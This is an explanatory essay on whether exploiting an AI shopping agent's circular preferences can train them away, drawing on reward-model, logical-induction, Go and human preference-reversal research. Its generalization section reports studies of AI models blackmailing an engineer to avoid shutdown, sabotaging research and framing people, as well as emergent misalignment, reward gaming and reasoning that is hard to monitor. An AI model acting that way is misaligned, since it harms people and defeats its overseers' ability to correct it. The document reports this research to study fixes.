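Circular preferences produce losses that training can penalize. Enough corrections of individual cases can add up to a ranking, but the process may be very slow. One example is a learner that doesn't generalize at all. It has a strict preference between every pair of n options, stores each preference separately, and changes only one with each correction.

Let sᵢ be the number of options that option i beats. There are C(n, 3) ways to choose three options, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three options form no cycle exactly when one of them beats both of the others. Option i does so in C(sᵢ, 2) of the sets, one for each pair of options it beats. The rest are cycles:

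number of cycles = C(n, 3) − Σᵢ C(sᵢ, 2)

Each of the three phone plans beats one other, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1. When there is a strict preference between every pair of options, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so counting cycles of three is enough. If the count is zero, a single ranking fits all the preferences.

Now suppose the developer patches a cycle by reversing the agent's preference for i over j. Option i beats one fewer option and j beats one more. C(sᵢ, 2) falls by sᵢ − 1 and C(sⱼ, 2) rises by sⱼ, so the number of cycles changes by

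sᵢ − sⱼ − 1

If i beats at least two more options than j does, this is positive and the patch creates more cycles than it removes.

Suppose the phone company adds plans D and E. The agent prefers A and C to both of them, prefers both of them to B, and prefers D to E. A and C each beat three other plans, D beats two, and B and E each beat one. The formula gives 10 − 7 = 3 cycles. One is the original, and the other two run from B to C, then to D or E, and back to B. A developer responding to a complaint about the original cycle can reverse any of its three preferences.

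- Reversing A over B changes the count by 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. It breaks the original circle but creates two others, because the agent now prefers B to A, A to D and D to B, and likewise with E.
- Reversing B over C changes the count by 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 and leaves a consistent ranking.
- Reversing C over A changes the count by 3 − 3 − 1 = −1.

These changes add up to −3, as they do for any three-option cycle, because each s appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A developer who reverses a randomly chosen link therefore removes one cycle on average. Since this holds at every step until no cycles are left, the expected number of patches equals the initial number of cycles.

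If the agent's preferences are random, each set of three options has a one in four chance of forming a cycle, because two of the eight possible combinations of preferences are circular. Ten options then have 30 cycles on average, and 100 options have 40,425. At one patch every five hours, 40,425 patches would take about 23 years. The developer would also reverse each pair about eight times on average, since 100 options make only 4,950 pairs. The developer could instead impose a ranking directly with at most 2,475 changes, because for any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of the agent's existing preferences.

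Real models are much more consistent than this, as the portfolio experiments showed, and they don't store each preference separately. If only 1 percent of the sets of three formed cycles, 100 options would have 1,617 cycles. A developer could also choose which link to reverse, because every cycle has at least one link whose reversal lowers the total number of cycles. But finding that link requires knowing how the agent compares the plans in the cycle with all the others, and a complaint about three swaps doesn't include that.

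Teaching the agent to refuse trades is quicker than teaching it a ranking. Suppose each patch stops the agent from swapping between two plans in either direction. This removes a preference without adding one, so it can't create a cycle, and 100 options need at most 4,950 patches, one for each pair. But the agent also loses the good trades between those plans. A learner that corrects one case at a time may therefore learn to refuse trades long before it would learn a ranking.

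### One score for each option

A learner that gives each option a single score can't have circular preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Correcting an option's score can also affect its comparisons with every other option. With 100 options, changing two scores can affect 197 of the 4,950 comparisons.

Most reward models score responses this way, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one response. Lambert explains that developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes an underlying assumption that every response has a fixed true value and that raters disagree only because each adds a personal bias. The model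 therefore treats circular preferences in the data as noise.

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer plan A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and 80 percent prefer C to A. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores for the plans are equal, and an agent trained on them has no reason to pay to swap one plan for another. But if raters compare C with A twice as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks C above B above A. It also predicts that 56 percent of raters prefer B to A, although 80 percent actually prefer A to B. This ranking has no cycle, but it results from how often the developer asked for each comparison.

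Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, tested such a model on four sets of deliberately circular comparisons. In one, honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. The Bradley–Terry model correctly predicted 50 to 63 percent of the choices. It couldn't have done much better, because any ranking of three options contradicts at least one of the three comparisons in a circle.

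Their alternative, which gives each response several numbers instead of one, predicted every choice. With two numbers, the responses can be arranged like points around a clock face, each preferred to the next one clockwise. The model was also more accurate than Bradley–Terry on a general benchmark, averaging 82.3 percent against 74.9 with a small base model, and 91.9 against 90.6 with a larger one.

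*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both criticize standard reward models for being unable to represent circular preferences. Developers thus have a reason to replace the single score with a signal that can represent them and so match their raters better, but they would lose the single score's guarantee against circular preferences.

### Why a transitive reward model is not enough

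Giving each response a single score doesn't rule out the circle, because each of the phone seller's offers is a different prompt. Accepting can score higher than refusing for all three swaps without contradiction, since each offer has its own two scores. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't link the prompts either, because it uses only the differences between scores within a prompt. Adding 10 to both scores for one offer would change none of the formula's predictions.

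The circle would be impossible if the scores depended only on the plan and the money the customer ended up with. Let V be the value of a plan in dollars. Accepting all three $1 swaps would then require V(C) − V(A), V(B) − V(C) and V(A) − V(B) each to be greater than 1. But

[V(C) − V(A)] + [V(B) − V(C)] + [V(A) − V(B)] = 0

so at least one of the swaps would have to score below a refusal.

Comparing responses to different prompts could push a reward model in this direction. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt, and they argue that comparisons between prompts can be more informative. In the phone plan example, a rater could compare a conversation that ended on plan A with another that also ended on plan A but cost $3. The reward model would still have to generalize from very little, because each response typically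 appears in only one comparison.

Even rewording a prompt can change the scores. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. Changing only the format of the answers to math problems could lower a model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. The paper proposes training reward models to score paraphrases similarly. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from visual records whether a task succeeded. One kind of rewording made some general-purpose models reverse their verdicts on more than half of the records. Models built specifically to give rewards were much steadier, so training for the purpose seems to help.

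A perfectly consistent reward model could still produce an inconsistent agent. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the ideal result. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

π(y) / π(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] × e^([r(y) − r(y′)] / τ)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π the trained one, r the reward and τ the strength of the penalty. Suppose refusing either of two offers earns one point more than accepting it, and τ is 1. If the agent accepted the first offer 90 percent of the time and the second 50 percent of the time before training, it will accept them 77 percent and 27 percent of the time afterward. It will still usually accept the first offer and refuse the second, even though the reward for refusing is the same for both.

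In practice, training falls short of this ideal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested whether models trained on preference data gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the leading models it examined did so less than 60 percent of the time on common datasets. The paper attributes much of this to direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model and has trouble correcting even mild errors in the starting model's ranking. These are older models, and the probability of a written response isn't the same as a choice between phone plans. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trained model's ranking matches the one in its training data.

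### Logical induction

Two mathematical results concern learners that face endless attempts to exploit them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability serves as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 60 percent, traders can buy or sell shares in it for 60 cents, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true.

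The traders are computer programs. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it. (The exact condition is that the time a trader needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that any reasoner that meets it becomes coherent in the limit, meaning that its probabilities settle on values that obey the laws of probability. Suppose two statements can't both be true, but the price of "one or the other" stays 5 cents below the sum of their separate prices. A trader can buy the combined share, sell the separate ones, gain 5 cents, and do the same the next day. This would be exploitation, so the difference has to disappear. The trader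 doesn't need to know whether either statement is true, just as the phone seller doesn't need to know which plan is best.

This result comes closest here to proving that exploitation produces coherence, but the algorithm limits its losses in advance instead of correcting itself after them. Each day it simulates a growing pool of traders, works out how they would respond to different prices, and chooses prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. The pool's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain stays below $1. This requires the traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so that there is always a price at which they stop trading.

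A single trader can gain more than the pool, because others in the pool may lose. The algorithm gives trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, a weight of 2^−(k+b), and the proof shows that this trader can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144. The guarantee therefore rules out endless exploitation but allows a great deal of it. No one can calculate in general how long the learning will take. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function gives a deadline by which every provable statement will have a probability close to 1. They say their algorithm isn't meant for practical use.

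The result also concerns beliefs, whereas the shopping agent's problem is in its preferences. The reasoner gradually learns which statements are true from a supply of proofs. The agent has no comparable way to learn whether plan A is better than plan C unless its principal tells it.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

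The agent must meet two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised. One way to build such an agent is to have hypotheses bid in an auction for control of each decision. The winner pays what it promised and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

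Suppose a seller repeatedly offers the agent the phone-plan circle. Each round covers the whole series of swaps, and the agent earns 0.7 for going round and 0.8 for refusing. One hypothesis always recommends refusing and predicts a reward of 0.8. Because that prediction is always correct, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimate of its own reward must eventually stay at or above 0.8. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn at least 0.8 on average, which means it almost always refuses.

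Under the general theorem, an agent that can easily identify an option with a guaranteed reward in each round will earn at least that much on average in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The agent also tests hypotheses that predict a higher reward from accepting good trades, so it doesn't simply become wary. Training mainly on complaints doesn't give an agent this incentive to try good trades.

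An agent's total loss can keep growing even if its average loss per round approaches zero. A seller could exploit the agent for $3 in each of rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million rounds, the seller would have done this 1,000 times and taken $3,000, but the average loss would be only 0.3 cents a round and still falling. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent's preferences are coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion would imply the kind of coherence that logical induction provides.

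### How real feedback compares

Both results depend on far better feedback than a shopping agent's developer is likely to have. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent sees a correct reward after every decision. In the earlier invented example, 5,000 exploited conversations produced only 50 signals, some with the wrong sign. Their agent also learns to maximize only the current round's reward. If each swap were a separate round and raters rewarded each acceptance, it would learn to accept every swap around the circle.

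Another difference is that the theorems' guarantees apply only as the number of rounds grows without limit. A seller who made one attempt an hour would get through 1,680 rounds in the 70 days before a new model generation, and the guarantees don't cover what happens in those rounds. The next model may also have different inconsistencies, whereas the learners in the theorems keep everything they have learned.

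Live reinforcement learning most closely resembles Oesterheld and colleagues' setting, because it returns rewards quickly and keeps updating the same model. It would need rewards that cover the whole series of swaps, and the agent would have to try trades it currently refuses. Adversarial training is closer to logical induction, since the developer simulates exploiters and corrects the model before exploiters reach any customers. But logical induction eventually considers every reasonably fast trading strategy, while an attacker like GPT-Red searches only for the failures its developer rewards it for finding.

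## Evidence on how far corrections generalize

A shopping agent trained on a limited batch of corrections might learn a consistent ranking or only learn to refuse one seller's script, depending on how far it generalizes. Researchers have measured this kind of generalization in language models, Go programs and people, though mostly for faults other than circular preferences.

### Right actions and the reasons for them

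In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in Anthropic's own models. Its main measure was how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model originally misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

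In their first attempt, they had Claude generate dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved properly, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

Adding explanations made much more difference. The researchers generated new responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its values in the new set. Training on the new responses cut the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1 percent.

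By this measure the fault had almost disappeared. However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem after release. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a fault harder to detect without doing much to fix it. A developer would take the same risk by training the shopping agent on the phone-plan circles used to test it.

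A different dataset did better on both measures. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model doesn't have to act. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehavior.

Training in a different situation wasn't enough by itself. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, almost as often as with no extra training. Good explanations therefore seem to account for most of the improvement on the test itself, while training in a different situation also improved results on the broader assessment.

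Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behavior had used ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses to send email or run programs. When the model acted as an agent, it apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. It also misbehaved more when the scenario's AI was not named Claude, so the earlier correction seems to have depended partly on that name. A shopping agent could similarly learn to refuse a circle of swaps from a "seller" but accept it from a "loyalty program".

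Less direct methods also worked. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of unneeded tools to harmful chat requests also made training carry over somewhat better to the agent scenarios.

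None of this research tests whether a model's preferences are consistent. A model that blackmails people to stay in operation may have perfectly consistent preferences, and the researchers were changing what it valued or how it understood its role. But the results do suggest correcting the shopping agent by training it to advise customers who receive a series of offers and to explain why they should compare the last plan with the first.

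That training might produce only a class patch, since an agent can learn to check for circles without learning how much coverage is worth. An agent's behavior can also differ from its advice, as when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent agreed to end discounts but soon resumed them. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods might not stop a model from gaming its rewards if the training tasks encourage it. If users' ratings kept rewarding each phone swap, they would teach the agent the opposite of what it learned from the explanations.

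The portfolio experiment, in which a model applied a utility function it had learned in training to new menus, comes closer to testing consistency. But those menus offered the same kind of choice as in training, so the result doesn't show that a way of ranking phone plans would carry over to hotel rooms.

### How typical the good results are

Anthropic's researchers don't expect alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, to usually generalize this well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets before they found ones whose effects generalized. A developer that trained on whatever complaints arrived wouldn't be selecting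 datasets this way, so its results would probably be closer to what Lindsey described.

Lindsey also explains why it is becoming harder to check what a model has learned. Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the shopping agent refuses a swap, its explanation may not reveal whether it compared the plans or distrusted the seller. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity. Until those are reliable, a developer would still need to test the agent with new exploits and harmless trades.

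*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. It worked on one fault at a time, searching the literature, proposing a training method, training a target model for about 30 minutes and trying to improve the scores. The best methods reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researcher hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

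For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than Claude's best. Finding a correction that generalizes may therefore soon depend less on researchers' time, at least for measurable faults.

These corrections may have carried over partly because each method had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one test. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), for example, lists three benchmarks for privacy violations. A developer could do the same for inconsistent preferences by combining tests for circular choices, effects of menu order and effects of irrelevant options. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that such a project is feasible, but it would start with a decision to measure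 consistency and wouldn't need anyone to exploit the agent.

The experiment also leaves open an important part of the fifth premise, which is whether correcting one fault also reduces others. Claude worked on each fault separately, and the reported tests of generalization concern the fault it was trying to correct, so they don't show whether a correction for deception also reduced sycophancy. For the shopping agent, the comparable question is whether removing its circular preferences among phone plans would also stop it from changing its choice when a seller reorders the menu.

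### When narrow training changes too much

Training on a narrow dataset can also make a model misbehave broadly. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 studies in which this happened. In the best known of these, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did.

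A control experiment shows that the code alone didn't cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile elsewhere. How the model generalized seems to have depended on why someone in its position would write such code. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that explanations mattered more than the right action alone.

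The same ambiguity would affect training on exploited conversations. Suppose a developer trains the shopping agent on thousands of transcripts in which it refuses a seller's offer. The agent might infer that it should compare total costs, but it might instead infer that sellers are dishonest, that its principal hates change, or that a good agent is uncooperative. Any of these inferences would produce the same refusals in the training data. If the agent inferred that it should be uncooperative, it might start refusing its own principal's requests.

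Developers can't always recognize such a risk from the examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues cite another study in which training on individually harmless biographical facts led to broad misbehavior. A developer who checked the shopping agent's training data one transcript at a time could likewise approve every refusal and miss what the agent would learn from all of them together.

These studies weaken the idea that corrections stay narrow by default, because they show that a limited set of examples can change a model's behavior in many situations. Training on exploitation involving phone plans could therefore, in principle, also affect how an agent books hotels. But none of the studies measured whether preferences became consistent, and a broad change in behavior need not make them consistent. The shopping agent, for example, could become distrustful everywhere and still have circular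 preferences.

### Go programs that lost to new versions of an old trick

Go is an unusually clean test of the fifth premise because the other four hold almost by design. An attacker exploits the program, every game leaves a complete record, the score correctly records each defeat, and the developer can train on the games immediately. If exploitation still fails to produce a general correction, missing or misleading reports can't be the reason.

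Go players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but by late 2022 researchers had trained an attacker program that beat it in 97 percent of games. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won against KataGo by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring's shape.

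In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had introduced one of them in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But the researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defensive training, and it won up to 92 percent of games with a slight variation of its old strategy.

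The researchers also found a quite different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and later loses heavily elsewhere on the board. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from a newer cyclic one to its training. Another cyclic attacker then won 56 percent of games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The attacker was the opponent in 18 percent of KataGo's training games. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in over 95 percent of games, and later versions continued to beat the earlier attackers. Yet the last attacker won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo at the deepest level of search, even though its training used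 about a quarter as much computing power.

The researchers then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5 percent of KataGo's training effort. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched to a moderate depth, but only 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as much. It also used a cyclic attack. All the attackers from the nine rounds had used the same basic trick, though the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it differed. Human players found these differences subtle and could defend against all the attackers about equally well.

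KataGo had learned a series of instance patches, in the sense used for the shopping agent. The attacks it had seen were plenty of evidence that rings can be vulnerable, but it didn't learn this general idea, which people can explain to a beginner. A shopping agent trained on one phone-plan circle after another might fail in the same way.

The third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use. The new program played at the level of top humans but lost 78 percent of its games to a cyclic attacker trained against it. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program practices only against itself. This leaves out many situations, much as training without dishonest sellers leaves out the middle of the phone-plan circle.

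These defenses still helped somewhat, because each made a successful attack more expensive. That could be enough to stop a phone seller. If finding a new circle cost $10,000 and the seller made $3 from each completed circle, the seller would have to complete 3,334 circles to make a profit. But the seller could recover the cost if many customers used the same agent, and a circle among phone plans would probably be much cheaper to find than a winning strategy in Go.

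Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, which gave them some hope that training against a large enough collection of attacks could protect a program completely. The main obstacle was producing those attacks, since training the attackers had taken 18 times as much computing power as training the defenses. They also suggested updating a program while its attackers are still learning, as live reinforcement learning might do for the shopping agent.

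Some later or parallel work has produced more robust systems. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 program that combined two types of neural network and was more robust on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable. In language models, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, after large-scale adversarial training, on attacks and tasks they had kept out of that training. The model resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks, depending on the test, but they still describe robustness as "far from solved".

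KataGo's fault is closer to a mistaken belief than to an inconsistent preference like the one in the phone plans. It always prefers winning to losing, but it loses because it misjudges which stones are safe. KataGo also can't read an explanation, whereas a language model can, and the advice experiment suggests that explanations may help a correction carry over. The Go results therefore give more reason to worry about training on losses alone than about training that also explains them.

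### People who lost real money

Experiments on people come closest to the phone-plan case because they used actual money pumps against inconsistent choices. They build on preference reversal. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize. People chose the bet they preferred and later put a price on each one separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other.

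Suppose the safer bet offers a 90 percent chance of $4, and the long shot a 25 percent chance of $16. Someone prefers the safer bet in a direct choice but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.50. The person now has neither bet and is $1.50 poorer. Their preferences form a circle like the one among phone plans, with sums of money in place of one of the plans.

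Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the reversal came from how people set prices. People start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, so a large prize pulls the price up. The reversal would then be similar to a language model's sensitivity to menu order, since the answer depends partly on how someone asks the question. Cox and Grether (1993) found some support for this in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, with fewer reversals in choice tasks than in pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone.

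Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, used trades like these against people whose choices and prices conflicted. About three transactions were enough to eliminate these preference reversals. An earlier experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found a weaker effect, in which trading reduced the size of the reversals more than their frequency.

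This is good evidence that exploitation can correct an inconsistency in the setting where it occurs, but it doesn't show that the people became more consistent in general. They might have learned only to put lower prices on long shots when an experimenter was ready to trade, which would be a class patch.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality Spillovers*, tested whether penalizing reversals in one setting also reduces them in another, so of all these experiments, theirs bears most directly on the fifth premise. Participants made decisions about gambles for real money, where the experimenters exploited any reversals, and about hypothetical gambles involving environmental goods, where they did not. Reversals became less common in both settings.

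Even so, the two settings were similar. In both, participants chose between a safer gamble and a riskier one and then priced each, so they could apply the same lesson without generalizing very far. For the shopping agent, this would be like correcting circular preferences among phone plans and then testing for them among internet plans. The result is weaker evidence about whether the correction would extend to a different kind of inconsistency, such as choosing differently when the seller quotes yearly prices.

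Participants in the spillover experiment also became more consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier gamble, while their choices between the gambles changed less. This was enough to protect them from the trader, but the lower prices weren't necessarily more accurate. Suppose someone who really prefers the riskier gamble learns to price it at $3 while still pricing the safer one at $3.50. A trader can then reverse the original money pump by selling them the safer gamble for $3.50, swapping it for the riskier one, and buying that back for $3, for a profit of 50 cents.

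### Whether markets reveal preferences or create them

Researchers replying to these experiments have asked where the new consistency comes from. People may have learned from the market to act on stable preferences they already had, or the market may have given them new ones. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, call the second possibility the shaping hypothesis. They suggest that people who are unsure what something is worth may take the market price as a hint.

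If a market only helps people discover their own preferences, the prices they see shouldn't affect what they finally decide a bet is worth, but if it shapes their preferences, their bids should move toward those prices. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested this in repeated auctions, focusing on the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to give it up. Bids tended to move toward earlier market prices, which supports the view that markets shape preferences at least to some extent.

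*Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies – and Creates New Ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports that experience in repeated markets reduced the usual preference reversal but could leave people inconsistent in another way. A researcher who counted only the usual reversal would have recorded a success. A developer should therefore check the shopping agent for new circles as well as checking whether the old one has gone.

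Shaping may be the more likely explanation for an AI agent, because its choices may not come from a single ranking that training could uncover. If the agent draws on several rankings, as some research on language models suggests, feedback could strengthen one of them or produce a new one. The resulting ranking might be consistent but still reflect the sellers' offers more than the principal's wishes. If sellers mostly promoted plan C, for instance, the agent might learn to rank it first. Nobody could then lead the agent through a cycle of trades, but a principal who needed good coverage would be worse off than one who had occasionally lost $3.

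People can also become more consistent without losing money. Preference reversals have disappeared when people watched a series of gambles played out before deciding. Seeing what a long shot usually pays apparently had the same effect as losing money to a trader. A developer could likewise show the shopping agent what customers gained and lost from different plans, without waiting for a seller to exploit it.

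### Why people may learn more from a loss than a model does

The people in these experiments took part in every trade and saw their money go down, so they could notice the loss as it happened. A trained model usually lacks these advantages. The shopping agent, for example, may see each offer in a separate conversation and never see the customer's bill, and its developer may see even less.

They also bore the loss themselves, so losing $1.50 gave them an immediate reason to change their prices, and losing $15 would have given them a stronger one. A model has no money of its own, and a loss affects its training only through the reward its developer assigns. If that reward is a thumbs-down, a customer's loss of $3 may have the same effect on the weights as a loss of $300.

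Perhaps most importantly, people can work out why they lost. Someone who has just sold a bet for less than they paid can look back over the trades, see that their prices conflicted with their choice, and apply the lesson to other gambles. This may be why the effect of a few trades could carry over to a second setting. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty makes the actions that led to it less likely without identifying which of them was the mistake, and the model doesn't have to understand why it was penalized.

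A language model can sometimes do this reasoning within a conversation. If the shopping agent could see all three swaps and the fees, it might recognize that it was trading in a circle and refuse the next offer, but its weights would stay the same. To make the lesson last, a developer could train the model on an explanation of what went wrong, as Kutasov and colleagues did with ethical dilemmas. The developer would then supply much of what the people in these experiments worked out for themselves, including which loss mattered, what caused it and where else the lesson should apply.
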